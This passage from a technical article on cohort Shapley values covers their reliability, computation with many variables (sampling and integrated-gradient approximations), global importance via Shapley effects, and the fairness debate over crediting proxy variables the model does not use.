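The method's range is least reliable for small cohorts. If a cohort contains two people with predictions of 60 and 80, its weighted mean always falls between those numbers, even if a larger sample would have included similar people with predictions of 30. If it contains only the target, its mean does not vary. In the equal-shares case, only the overall average varies, and each variable gets 1/*d* of that variation, so the range can be very narrow even though the attributions are uninformative. The theoretical justification that Mase and colleagues cite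 for the method applies to large samples.

The bootstrap also holds the similarity rule, the list of variables and the model fixed. If the model was trained on the same observations, a new sample would have produced a different model too. Mase and colleagues avoided this complication because Northpointe had trained COMPAS on other data. They acknowledge that they picked one defendant because his or her attribution was extreme, and that the range they report for that person does not account for this selection.

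### Is the choice arbitrary?

*The problem with cutting up continuous variables* (2015), a blog post about data analysis, lists the decisions that binning requires, including how many bins to use, where to put the cut-offs, and whether to make the bins equally wide. It also raises the question of how much an analyst can "fiddle about" with them before the conclusions become unreliable. The refused applicant could fairly ask the bank these questions. In the two-variable example, a bank that did not want *x*₁ to appear as the main reason could choose a tolerance of 2.

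Mase and colleagues concede that defining similarity is a burden. They argue that people can inspect and debate the definition one variable at a time, whereas the alternatives they have seen hide it in a second black box or derive it partly from the responses. They doubt that anyone would accept an automatic judgement of a model's fairness without seeing which cases were treated as similar.

This is a good reason to prefer an open rule to a hidden one, but a bank can still choose an open rule to get the answer it wants. A critic can see that the bank chose a tolerance of 2, but needs the data to find out that a tolerance of 1 would have given a different answer. The cohorts are also much harder to inspect than the rules that create them, because thirteen variables produce 8,192 cohorts for each target.

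The defence is more convincing when the analyst had little freedom. For COMPAS, Mase and colleagues took their groups for age and prior arrests from earlier studies of the same data, so they could not have tailored the groups to their results. For other data, they suggested in 2020 that subject-matter experts set the tolerances, and they left the question of how finely to divide a variable to future research.

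As a precaution, researchers who use propensity scores can repeat the analysis with different numbers of strata. The bank could do the same by computing the applicant's attributions at several reasonable tolerances. If income ranks first at all of them, the choice of tolerance hardly matters to her. If the top variable changes, the bank should show her each result with the tolerance that produced it.

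## Computing cohort Shapley with many variables

Exact cohort Shapley needs a cohort mean for every subset of the variables, which is 2^*d* means for each target. The Shapley formula then uses *d* × 2^(*d*−1) differences between these means, one for each pair of subsets that differ by a single variable. The 13 Boston variables give 53,248 differences for each target neighbourhood. With 1,024 variables, the number of differences has 311 digits.

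Mase and colleagues timed three methods on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-8700 processor. The times cover every observation in each data set:

| | Titanic | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 1,045 | 506 |
| Variables | 6 | 13 |
| Cohort Shapley | 6.27 seconds | 1,410.6 seconds |
| Baseline Shapley | 21.58 seconds | 9,489.9 seconds |
| All baseline Shapley | 32.7 seconds | 20,994.8 seconds |

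Cohort Shapley was the fastest both times, probably because it averages stored predictions while the other two run the model on hybrid inputs. The exact ratios of the running times must also depend on the software, since all baseline Shapley took only about twice as long as baseline Shapley on the Boston data, even though it used 506 reference points instead of one.

Cohort Shapley took 2.8 seconds per Boston neighbourhood. If the time only doubles with each added variable, a single target with 30 variables would take about four days, and one with 40 would take about twelve years.

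### Sampling random orders

An analyst can average over a random sample of the *d*! orders of the variables instead of using every subset. Each sampled order requires computing *d* new cohort means and gives one change in the mean for every variable. The estimates are correct on average, and they satisfy the efficiency axiom because the changes within each order add up to the full difference. Their error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sampled orders, so halving it requires four times as many orders.

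Different orders often pass through the same subsets, and *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) recommends storing the value of each subset to avoid computing it again. With cohort Shapley, a program can also stop working through an order once only the target is left in the cohort, because every later change is zero.

Another improvement is to run each order forwards and backwards, so that a variable that comes early in one comes late in the other. In an example with ten variables, *Shapley Values* (2025) found that this gave steadier estimates than a version of KernelSHAP that samples each subset together with its complement. The KernelSHAP version needs only two subset values per pair, against twenty for a pair of orders, so it may be better when each value is slow to compute. A cohort mean is usually quick to compute, which favours sampling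 orders.

The number of orders needed depends on how much the changes vary, not on how many there are. Mase and colleagues point out that sampling would work badly if nearly all the changes were negligible, because a random sample would miss most of the few that matter. They consider this unlikely for cohort Shapley and have not seen it happen.

With many variables, a sample of orders seems quite likely to contain few useful changes for each variable, because cohorts shrink so fast. Suppose that half of 2,000 observations match the target on each variable, independently of the others. A cohort then shrinks to little more than the target after about 11 variables. If there are 1,024 variables, a given variable is among the first 11 in only about 1% of orders, and revealing it changes nothing in nearly all the others. A sample of 500 orders would contain about five useful changes for each variable.

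### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which an earlier section compared with baseline Shapley, do not use orders of the variables. Each subset of the variables corresponds to a corner of a *d*-dimensional cube, where coordinate *z*ⱼ is 1 if variable *j* is in the subset and 0 if it is not. An order is then a path along the cube's edges from the all-zeros corner to the all-ones corner, with each step changing one coordinate from 0 to 1. The Shapley value averages the changes in *v* over all such paths.

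Integrated gradients take the straight line between the same two corners, raising all the coordinates together from 0 to 1. This requires a value function that is defined inside the cube as well as at the corners. The attribution for variable *j* is the average slope of *v* in the direction of *z*ⱼ along the line:

ψⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂*v*/∂*z*ⱼ (α, …, α) dα

The attributions sum to the difference in *v* between the two corners, so efficiency still holds. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed this rule in 1974 for games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan applied it to neural networks in 2017.

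The earlier example (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³, with a target of (5, 1) and a reference point of (0, 0), shows why the two rules can disagree. On the cube, the function is (5*z*₁ + *z*₂)³, which expands to

125*z*₁³ + 75*z*₁²*z*₂ + 15*z*₁*z*₂² + *z*₂³

The Shapley value uses only the corners, where *z*₁² and *z*₁ are equal, so it splits the 75 equally. Integrated gradients give two thirds of the 75 to variable 1 because *z*₁ is squared in that term, and likewise give two thirds of the 15 to variable 2. Together, these two terms account for the difference of 10 between the two methods' attributions.

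The two rules agree exactly when the function is multilinear, meaning that no coordinate appears with a power above one. Hama and colleagues prove that the rules also agree for some other functions, including any product that applies the same smooth function to each coordinate, such as exp(*z*₁)exp(*z*₂), and any sum of such products.

### Fading out the observations that differ

Ordinary integrated gradients are unsuitable for many tabular datasets about people. The method needs a differentiable model, which a random forest is not. It also evaluates the model at artificial points along the line between two inputs, and for a yes-or-no variable there may be no meaningful value halfway between yes and no.

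Hama and colleagues avoid these problems by changing the weights of real observations and leaving the inputs alone. They call their method integrated gradient cohort Shapley, or IGCS. It has five steps:

1. Mark every observation as similar or not similar to the target on each variable, exactly as in cohort Shapley.
2. Give each observation a weight that starts at 1, and multiply it by 1 − *z*ⱼ for every variable *j* on which the observation differs from the target.
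3. Let *v*(**z**) be the weighted mean of the predictions.
4. Calculate the slope of *v* with respect to each *z*ⱼ.
5. Raise all the *z*ⱼ together from 0 to 1 in small equal steps, and average the slopes.

At a corner of the cube, every weight is 0 or 1 and *v* is an ordinary cohort mean. Between corners, observations that differ from the target fade out gradually. If observation *i* differs from the target on *m*ᵢ variables, its weight on the straight line is (1 − α)^*m*ᵢ, and the slope for variable *j* is

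Σ (1 − α)^(*m*ᵢ − 1) [ *v* − *f*(**x**ᵢ) ] / Σ (1 − α)^*m*ᵢ

The upper sum covers only the observations that differ from the target on variable *j*, while the lower sum covers all observations. A variable gets positive credit when the observations it downweights have predictions below the current mean.

In the earlier example of five people with colours and breakfasts, the target has weight 1 halfway along the line, the three people who differ from the target in one way have weight 1/2 each, and the person who differs in both has weight 1/4. The weighted mean there is 49.1, compared with 40 at the start of the line and 80 at the end. Integrating along the whole line gives 36.6 for colour and 3.4 for breakfast, while the exact cohort Shapley values are 35 and 5.

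Each step takes work proportional to *n* × *d*, so *R* steps require on the order of *n* × *R* × *d* basic operations. For 2,000 observations, 1,024 variables and 50 steps, this is about 100 million operations per target.

### When the approximation is close

IGCS equals cohort Shapley exactly when *v*(**z**) is multilinear. It usually isn't, because *v* is the weighted total of the predictions divided by the sum of the weights, and a ratio of two multilinear functions is usually not multilinear. Hama and colleagues trace the resulting errors partly to variables on which two observations both differ from the target. Multiplying the two observations' weights squares the factor 1 − *z*ⱼ, so the variable counts double, like the squared coordinates in the previous example.

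They argue that the errors should be small when there are many variables. The target always has weight 1. Where the other weights add up to almost nothing, the sum of the weights is close to 1, so *v* is close to the multilinear total. Their argument assumes that every other observation differs from the target on at least a fraction *a* of the variables, though they also allow for exact duplicates of the target. At a random point in the cube, the probability that the other weights add up to *ε* or more is then at most

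(*n*²/*ε*) exp(−⌊*ad*⌋/4)

where ⌊*ad*⌋ is *ad* rounded down. The bound is tiny when *d* is much larger than log *n*, provided *a* is not too small. With 2,000 observations and *ε* = 0.01, it falls below one in a thousand if the others all differ from the target on at least 107 variables. With only 16 variables, it is far above 1 and therefore useless.

The argument also has a gap, because IGCS uses points along the diagonal of the cube, starting where every observation has full weight. By the time the other weights are negligible, the weighted mean is already almost equal to the target's prediction, so little credit is left to assign. For example, if every other observation differs from the target on exactly 107 variables and their weights add up to 0.01 when α is about 0.11, the mean has already moved 99% of the distance to the target's prediction. Nearly all the credit therefore comes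 from the small region before that point, where the approximation may fail. The argument makes a close match plausible but does not guarantee one, so the experiments matter more.

### Sixteen variables from particle physics

The first experiment used records of electron collisions at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A neural network predicted the combined mass of two particles from 16 variables describing their energy, momentum and charge. Two values of a variable counted as similar if they differed by no more than a tenth of its range. With 16 variables there are 65,536 cohorts per target, few enough for Hama and colleagues to compute exact cohort Shapley values for 2,000 collisions.

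They compared methods by the area between the curves (ABC), which scores how well a method orders the variables by importance. Higher is better, and a random order scores close to zero. The score has an insertion and a deletion version, and each can use either cohort means or predictions for hybrid inputs:

| | Insertion, cohort means | Deletion, cohort means | Insertion, hybrid inputs | Deletion, hybrid inputs |
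|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | 10.21 | 9.18 | 5.81 | 5.88 |
| IGCS | 9.73 | 8.84 | 6.08 | 6.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.26 | 2.19 | 18.29 | 16.32 |
| KernelSHAP | – | – | 18.54 | 16.75 |
| Uniqueness Shapley | 1.24 | 3.12 | – | – |
| Random order | −0.46 | 0.41 | – | – |

On cohort means, IGCS achieved about 95% of the exact method's score. When the researchers explained the model's errors instead of its predictions, IGCS scored 1.16 against the exact method's 1.24 for insertion, and 0.99 against 1.03 for deletion. These results are good evidence that IGCS orders the variables almost as well as cohort Shapley, but weaker evidence that the two methods' attributions are close, because ABC uses only the order of the attributions.

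The table is less useful for comparing IGCS with other kinds of method, because scores based on cohort means favour methods built on cohorts. Even uniqueness Shapley, which ignores the predictions, beat ordinary integrated gradients on deletion. The ranking reverses when scores are based on hybrid inputs, with KernelSHAP and ordinary integrated gradients scoring about three times as high as IGCS.

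### 1,024 variables from chemistry

The second experiment used 2,000 molecules from ZINC15, a chemical database. The outcome was logP, which measures how much more readily a molecule dissolves in fat than in water and helps chemists judge whether it could work as a drug. Each of the 1,024 yes-or-no variables recorded whether a molecule contained certain structural fragments, and two molecules were similar on a variable if they had the same value. The model was a neural network with one hidden layer.

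Exact cohort Shapley is impossible here, so Hama and colleagues compared IGCS with sampling. They ran both on a server with an Intel Xeon Gold 6132 processor and an Nvidia Tesla V100 graphics card, and scored them on the 2,000 molecules:

| | Insertion ABC | Deletion ABC | Seconds per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 2,049 samples | 0.052 | 0.063 | 0.517 |
| Sampling, 100,000 samples | 0.071 | 0.060 | 14.760 |
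| Sampling, 500,000 samples | 0.149 | 0.179 | 74.503 |
| IGCS, 50 steps | 0.318 | 0.637 | 0.516 |
| IGCS, 200 steps | 0.330 | 0.664 | 0.661 |

With 500,000 samples, sampling took 144 times as long as IGCS with 50 steps and got less than half of IGCS's insertion score. Mase and colleagues had thought such inefficiency unlikely. The smallest sample size, 2,049, is 2 × 1,024 + 1, which suggests that each sample is one cohort mean and that a forward and backward pass through one order of the variables takes 2,049 of them. If so, even 500,000 samples cover fewer than 500 orders.

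The scores for sampling were still rising when the experiment ended. With enough orders, sampling would converge on the exact cohort Shapley values, whose score is unknown. The experiment therefore shows that IGCS orders the variables far better than sampling does with a feasible amount of computation, but not how close IGCS comes to the exact values. It is also unclear whether the approximation argument covers these molecules. About a quarter of the variables are present in 26 or fewer of them, so two molecules agree on many fragments that both lack, and may differ on fewer than 107 variables.

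Hama and colleagues also examined single molecules. One chosen at random had a logP of 2.88, compared with an average of 1.22, and the attributions added up to 1.62 of the 1.66 difference. They blame the shortfall on the numerical integration. The attributions had chemically sensible signs. For example, the presence of nitrogen, which makes a molecule more soluble in water, received −0.017. But the most negative attribution, −0.028, was for a carbon chain that the molecule lacked. In an earlier study of a similar problem, chemists could not use KernelSHAP's explanations because so much of the credit went to missing features, and IGCS may have the same drawback.

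For the molecule with the largest prediction error, they compared the attributions for the true logP with those for the prediction. The prediction's attribution fell furthest short for a fragment variable present in only 26 molecules, which received 0.032 for the true value but 0.009 for the prediction. The model had apparently learned too little about this fragment from so few examples.

### Newer estimators

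Several recent methods estimate Shapley values for any value function, so they work with cohort means. Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2025, fits the same regression as KernelSHAP but samples the subsets differently. According to *RelShap* (2026), it first picks a subset size, with about the same probability for every size, and then picks a random subset of that size. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) rates Leverage SHAP as state of the art in accuracy, with sampling orders of the variables close behind.

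This choice of sizes does not suit cohort means when there are many variables. With 1,024 variables, about 99% of the sampled subsets would contain more than ten variables, and many of their cohorts would contain only the target. The error bounds for Leverage SHAP also depend on how well a linear function fits *v*, and a mean that changes as the first few variables are added and then stays constant is far from linear.

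According to *ShapleyOG* (2026), the usual sampling schemes are fixed in advance and take into account at most the size of a subset. An adaptive estimator, which uses the values seen so far to choose the next subset, might suit cohorts better, because some variables shrink a cohort much more than others. Other methods train a second model to predict *v* from the subset. According to *ShaplEIG* (2026), when this model consists of decision trees, the estimates need a further correction to converge to the true Shapley values.

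*SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) updates the KernelSHAP regression in small batches and blends each new estimate with the previous ones. For explanations of single predictions, this cut running time by about a third on a bicycle-rental data set and by up to 85% on a credit data set. These tests filled in absent variables from the marginal distribution. The method also accepts other value functions, but the savings may not carry over to cohort means.

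The fastest recent results depend on a value function built from products with one factor per variable. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) uses this structure and reports explaining a survival model with 396,065 variables in 0.36 seconds per patient. The sum of a cohort's predictions and the cohort's size can both be written as sums of such products, but the cohort mean is the ratio of the two and lacks this structure, so the method does not apply to it.

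## From one prediction to a whole data set

A cohort Shapley value explains one prediction. A bank may also want to know which variables matter most across all its applicants, which is called global importance. Averaging each variable's cohort Shapley values over everyone in the data does not measure this, because the average is usually zero for every variable, however important it is.

An example is the model *f*(**x**) = 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂, where each variable is −1 or +1 and all four combinations are equally common. The average prediction is 0. Two observations are similar on a variable if they have the same value for it. In the table, the signed values are ordinary cohort Shapley values, and the squared values come from a variant defined below.

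| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Prediction | Signed, *x*₁ | Signed, *x*₂ | Squared, *x*₁ | Squared, *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| (−1, 1) | −2 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The signed values average to zero over the whole data set, for any model, if the similarity rule sorts observations into separate groups, as equality and bins do. Everyone in a group has the same cohort mean, so the average of the cohort means over all observations is the overall mean ȳ. The value function ȳₜ(*u*) − ȳ therefore averages to zero for every subset *u*, and so does every attribution. All baseline Shapley values also average to zero, because swapping the target and the reference reverses the sign of each attribution. An average over part of the data set,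 such as one group of defendants, need not be zero and can still be informative.

Mase and colleagues avoid the cancellation by squaring the value function:

*v*(*u*) = (ȳₜ(*u*) − ȳ)²

They then apply the Shapley formula and call the result squared cohort Shapley. For the input (1, 1), the cohort mean is 2 when we know only *x*₁, 1 when we know only *x*₂, and 4 when we know both. The squares are 4, 1 and 16, so *x*₁ adds 4 if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, an average of 9.5. Over all four inputs, the squared cohort Shapley values average 4.5 for *x*₁ and 1.5 for *x*₂. These add up to 6, the variance of the predictions.

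Squaring the finished attributions would also stop them from cancelling, but the averages would then be 4.25 and 1.25, which leaves 0.5 of the variance unassigned.

### Splitting a variance into parts

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) also gives the shares of 4.5 and 1.5, without any local explanations. Fisher and Mackenzie used an early form of it in 1923 to study potato yields. Owen (2016), in a set of slides titled *Sobol’ Indices*, illustrates it with hypothetical yields for four potato varieties and three fertilisers. The average yield is 123.0 kg. The third fertiliser averages 19.4 kg more than that, and the second variety 5.4 kg more. Adding these main effects to the average gives 147.8 kg for that variety with that fertiliser, but the yield in Owen's table is 160.9 kg. The remaining 13.1 kg is the interaction between the two.

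The same procedure works for a model with independent random inputs. The part of *f* that belongs to a subset *u* is

*f*ᵤ(**x**) = E[*f*(**X**) | **X**ᵤ = **x**ᵤ] − Σᵥ *f*ᵥ(**x**), summing over every *v* that is smaller than *u* and contained in it

Each part therefore covers only what smaller subsets cannot explain. When the inputs are independent, the parts are uncorrelated, so their variances σᵤ² add up to the variance of *f*. In the example, the parts are 2*x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₁*x*₂, with variances 4, 1 and 1.

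The mathematician Ilya Sobol' used these variances to define two measures of importance. The closed index of a set of variables is the variance that those variables explain by themselves. The total index also includes the variance from their interactions with variables outside the set. The closed and total indices are 4 and 5 for *x*₁, and 1 and 2 for *x*₂.

Owen explains the total index as a limit on the damage an adversary could do by controlling some of the inputs. If the index is close to zero, an analyst can fix those inputs at any convenient value and study the rest. In a flood model with eight inputs, for example, the length and width of the river stretch each account for less than 0.1% of the variance in cost, while the maximum annual flow accounts for 48%.

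Neither index divides the variance among the variables. In the example, the variance is 6, but the closed indices add up to 5 and the total indices to 7. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) notes that the closed indices of single variables never add up to more than the variance, and the total indices never add up to less. This mismatch can make it hard to judge which of two variables is more important.

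In 2014, Owen took the closed index as the value function and worked out the Shapley value. Each σᵤ² is split equally among the variables in *u*:

φⱼ = Σᵤ σᵤ² / |*u*|, summing over every *u* that contains *j*

This gives *x*₁ a share of 4 + 1/2 = 4.5 and *x*₂ a share of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. A variable's share always lies between its closed and total indices. Mase and colleagues cite Plischke and colleagues for a tighter upper limit, the midpoint of the two indices. With two variables, the share equals this midpoint.

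### When the inputs depend on each other

If the inputs are dependent, the parts are no longer uncorrelated and their variances do not add up to the variance of the model. Owen and Prieur (2016) show this in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* for a linear model of two correlated normal variables. Suppose the model is *x*₁ + *x*₂, each variable has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Knowing *x*₁ also tells us something about *x*₂, so the main effect of *x*₁ is 1.5*x*₁ instead of *x*₁, and likewise for *x*₂. The two main effects add up to 1.5 times the prediction, and the formula corrects this with an "interaction" of −0.5*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂, although the model is additive. The variances of the three parts are 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75, which add up to 5.25, but the variance of the model is 3.

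Statisticians have developed versions of ANOVA for dependent inputs. Owen and Prieur object that one prominent version does not work for correlated normal variables, or for data with "holes", where some combinations of values never occur. It can also give negative importance to a variable that the model uses, ranking it below one that the model ignores. The usual way of estimating Sobol' indices also has a problem with holes, because it keeps some inputs fixed and redraws the others independently, producing hybrid inputs that may fall in the holes.

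The Shapley value requires only the variance explained by each subset,

*v*(*u*) = var(E[*f*(**X**) | **X**ᵤ])

and this exists whether or not the inputs are independent. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, proposed using it for dependent inputs, and the resulting shares are known as Shapley effects. They add up to the variance of *f*, and none is negative, because learning another variable can never reduce the variance explained. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold had used the same averaging in 1980 to divide the variance explained by a linear regression among its predictors.

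Owen and Prieur illustrate holes with the weight of a sea turtle, which may depend on whether the turtle is male and whether it is carrying eggs. The hole is the combination of the two, since no male carries eggs. Suppose, with invented weights, that females without eggs weigh 100 kg, females with eggs 110 kg and males 120 kg, and that the three kinds are equally common. The variance is 66.7. Knowing only whether a turtle has eggs explains none of it, because the turtles without eggs also average 110 kg. Knowing only the sex explains 50, and knowing both explains all 66.7. Eggs add 0 if they come first and 16.7 if they come second, so their Shapley effect is the average, 8.3. Sex gets the other 58.3. The calculation does not use a weight for a male with eggs.

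Shapley effects divide the variance, but they do not show how much of a variable's share is due to dependence. If the model is *f*(**x**) = *x*₁, and *x*₂ is normal and has correlation ρ with *x*₁, then *x*₂ gets a fraction ρ²/2 of the variance. At a correlation of 0.9, *x*₂ gets about 40%, even though the model does not use it. According to *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017), understanding how dependence affects the shares is the major remaining conceptual issue. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) reports that the limitations of Shapley effects have led researchers to develop newer indices.

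### Shapley effects as averages of local values

Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) point out that the choice of value function determines whether a Shapley value is local or global. A value function defined for one observation explains a single prediction, while one based on variance measures importance over a whole data set. Squared cohort Shapley connects the two, because its average over all observations equals the Shapley effects. The derivation assumes that the similarity rule sorts observations into bins.

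If we replace each value in the data with its bin, the cohort mean ȳₜ(*u*) is the expected prediction for an observation that shares the target's bins on the variables in *u*.

Second, calculate the variance of this expected prediction. Each of the *n* observations has the same weight, so

var(E[*f*(**X**) | **X**ᵤ]) = (1/*n*) Σₜ (ȳₜ(*u*) − ȳ)²

The left side is the value function for Shapley effects, and the right side is the value function for squared cohort Shapley, averaged over all targets.

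Third, apply the additivity axiom, which makes the Shapley effect of variable *j* the mean of its *n* squared cohort Shapley values.

An analyst can use this result to see how much each observation contributes to a variable's global importance. In the example with four inputs, the global importance of *x*₁ is 4.5, the average of four values that sum to 18. The input (1, 1) contributes 9.5 of that 18, which is more than half.

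The result applies to the binned data, so it leaves out differences in prediction between people who share all their bins. It is only approximate for distance rules, under which cohorts overlap. In the earlier example with the values 1 to 5 and the model *f*(*x*) = *x*, the predictions have a variance of 2. With a tolerance of 1, the five cohort means are 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 4.5, and their squared differences from the overall mean of 3 average only 1.3.

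### How a squared value can be negative

A single squared value can be negative, although the average of the squared values cannot be under binning. In the table, the input (1, −1) has a prediction of 0, which equals the average, so its two squared values must sum to 0. *x*₁ gets 1.5 and *x*₂ gets −1.5. If we learn *x*₁ first, the expected prediction moves from 0 to 2, and its squared distance from the average rises from 0 to 4. Learning *x*₂ then brings both back to 0. In the other order, *x*₂ raises the squared distance to 1 and *x*₁ lowers it to 0. Averaged over the two orders, *x*₂ changes the squared distance by (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5.

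A negative squared value therefore means that learning the variable, on balance, moves the expected prediction closer to the average, not that the variable lowers the prediction. When each variable shifts the cohort mean by the same amount in every order, its squared value is its signed value multiplied by the target's total deviation from the average. For someone with a below-average prediction, that deviation is negative, so the squared and signed values have opposite signs. For example, a variable that raised this person's prediction gets a negative squared value.

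Mase and colleagues observed this flip in their plots of the Titanic data. It can fail when variables interact. For the input (−1, 1), the prediction is below average, but the Shapley value of *x*₂ is 0.5 in both versions. Readers therefore still need the signed values to tell which way a variable moved a prediction.

### The Titanic passengers

Mase and colleagues applied these measures to 1,045 Titanic passengers with complete records. They fitted a logistic regression to predict each passenger's chance of survival from sex, age, ticket class, fare, the number of siblings and spouses aboard, and the number of parents and children aboard. Sex had the largest Shapley effect, followed by class and then fare.

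The signed local values reveal patterns that this ranking does not show. When Mase and colleagues ordered the passengers by predicted survival, those from about the 400th to the 600th mostly had negative values for sex and positive values for class, and their predictions were below average. Many were men who were not travelling in the lowest class. Their class improved their predicted chances, but not enough to make up for being male.

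The averages of the squared cohort values matched the Shapley effects except for "small numerical differences". Mase and colleagues do not explain these differences, but they counted passengers as similar when their ages and fares were close enough, so the equality was only approximate.

They also computed squared versions of two other methods. Baseline Shapley, with the average passenger as the reference, gave more importance to class and sex than the Shapley effects did, and less to the two counts of relatives. The all baseline Shapley method differed from the Shapley effects in the same direction but by more, and its values were nearly double those of cohort Shapley.

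The doubling follows from the definition. Squared all baseline Shapley compares the target with each passenger in turn and averages the squared differences, so the total for target *t* is

(1/*n*) Σᵢ (*f*(**x**ₜ) − *f*(**x**ᵢ))² = (*f*(**x**ₜ) − ȳ)² + the variance of the predictions

The total to divide, averaged over all targets, is twice the variance. Even a passenger with an exactly average prediction has a positive total. If the variables were independent, every variable's average would be exactly twice its Shapley effect, and halving the averages would correct them. In the four-input example, the averages are 9 and 3 instead of 4.5 and 1.5.

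Halving does not remove the differences in the Titanic data, where the variables are dependent. For passengers with high or low predictions, cohort Shapley gave fare considerable importance and sex less, while baseline Shapley gave fare little. Dependence probably explains the difference for fare, since a passenger's fare is a good indicator of their class. Mase and colleagues write that baseline Shapley "overestimates" class and sex, but it does so only relative to the Shapley effects, which credit a variable for the information it carries about the others.

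The methods also disagreed about the Boston neighbourhoods. Squared baseline Shapley gave the share of lower-status residents, the number of rooms and the crime rate much more importance than the Shapley effects did. It also ranked these three variables highest for case 205.

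## Credit for a variable the model never uses

Cohort Shapley can credit a variable that the model doesn't use, as it did for *x*₃ in the three-variable example. Critics consider this a defect, but Mase and colleagues think it is essential for checking whether a model is fair.

Suppose a lender's model predicts that everyone who lives in one district will default and that nobody else will. Half the applicants live there, and they are the only applicants who belong to an ethnic minority. Let *x*₁ be 1 for applicants who live in the district and 0 for the rest, and let *x*₂ be 1 for applicants who belong to the minority and 0 for the rest. The model is *f*(**x**) = *x*₁, so it never uses *x*₂, although the two variables are equal for every applicant. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) analyse the same model and data, without the lending story, in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable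 AI*.

The target lives in the district, so her inputs are (1, 1) and her prediction is 1. The average prediction is 1/2, which leaves 1/2 to divide between the two variables.

| Variables known | Average in marginal Shapley | Cohort mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| District | 1 | 1 |
| Minority | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Marginal Shapley gives the district 1/2 and minority membership 0. Cohort Shapley gives each 1/4, because we know the prediction once we learn either one, and learning the other then adds nothing.

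The copy doesn't have to be exact. If 90% of people in the district and 10% of people outside it belong to the minority, the cohort values are 0.3 for the district and 0.2 for minority membership. The marginal values are still 1/2 and 0.

### Advice and audits

An applicant who wants to know what to change needs the marginal answer. Her prediction would change if she moved out of the district, but not if she changed the ethnicity on her form. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that telling someone to change an unused variable to qualify for a loan would be bad advice.

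An attribution of zero for minority membership would badly mislead a regulator who wants to know how the model treats the minority, because the model predicts default for every minority applicant. In redlining, a lender deliberately uses such an association by leaving out a protected trait and relying on a proxy for it, such as a district.

Cohort values can mislead an applicant even about a variable that the model does use. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model is *f*(*x*, *y*) = 100*x* + *y*, and the data contain (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. The cohort value of *y* is about 16.1 for the target (1, 0) and about −7.9 for the target (1, 1). Raising *y* from 0 to 1 therefore increases the prediction from 100 to 101 but lowers the attribution by about 24. This happens because *y* = 0 occurs only with *x* = 1, so in these data *y* = 0 implies a high prediction. An applicant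 who wanted a higher prediction and read these values as advice would lower *y*, which would reduce the prediction.

### The case against the credit

Janzing and colleagues base their objection on the difference between observing a value and setting it. If we observe that an applicant belongs to the minority, we also learn where she lives. If we type a 1 into the minority field and leave the other fields alone, we learn nothing about where she lives. Pearl's notation for setting a value is "do", and for a model's inputs it gives

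E[*f*(**X**) | do(**X**ᵤ = **x**ₜ,ᵤ)] = E[*f*(**x**ₜ,ᵤ:**X**₋ᵤ)]

The right-hand side is the average that marginal Shapley uses when it copies the absent variables from whole observations.

Janzing and colleagues separate a person's true characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Their only causal assumption is that the entered numbers determine the output, which is true of any program. The argument does not depend on whether ethnicity affects where people live, or the reverse.

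They therefore conclude that Lundberg and Lee's marginal shortcut for SHAP was the correct quantity and that the conditional definition was a mistake, and they warn other researchers against trying to improve the software with better estimates of the conditional average.

They also tested both versions on linear models. They defined a variable's correct attribution as its coefficient times its distance from its mean, α*ⱼ*(*xⱼ* − E[*Xⱼ*]). Over 1,000 runs with three correlated normal variables, the marginal values came much closer to this than the conditional ones. They got similar results with ten variables and with sensor readings from smartphones. But that formula is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model, so the conditional version would have failed the test however well they estimated it. The experiments confirm that the two versions differ on real data but cannot show which one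 is right.

Sundararajan and Najmi worry that people will misread conditional attributions. If a company is required to keep a protected trait out of its model and does so, a conditional method may still give that trait a large attribution, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model responds to it. The researchers found that unused variables easily receive attributions. They fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients using the lasso, which drops variables it does not need. The model kept three of the ten variables (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), but conditional Shapley also gave nonzero attributions to the other seven.

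The danger is real, although an auditor who keeps in mind that a cohort value measures information would avoid it.

### The case for allowing it

Removing a protected trait from a model does not make the model fair. In the lender's case it changes nothing, because the district carries the same information. Researchers call the belief that removal is enough "fairness through unawareness", and Mase and colleagues cite several who found it unreliable. A method that changes inputs must give zero importance to any variable the model doesn't use, so it would find no bias against the protected group in the lender's model, whether or not there was any.

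An auditor using marginal Shapley could still find the problem by noticing that the district matters and then checking who lives there. This works well for one obvious proxy, but it is harder when a model uses dozens of variables that each reveal a little about ethnicity, since none of them may look suspicious alone.

Cohort Shapley can credit a variable only if the analyst includes it in the analysis, so an analyst who wants to explain the score using only the model's own inputs can leave ethnicity out.

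Mase and colleagues have a further argument, which concerns variables that the model might have used. When two variables carry nearly the same information, a fitting method may rely on one and drop the other for reasons that have little to do with the applicants. The four models in this table make identical predictions for everyone in the lender's data:

| Model | Marginal: district | Marginal: minority | Cohort: each |
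|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| *x*₂ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
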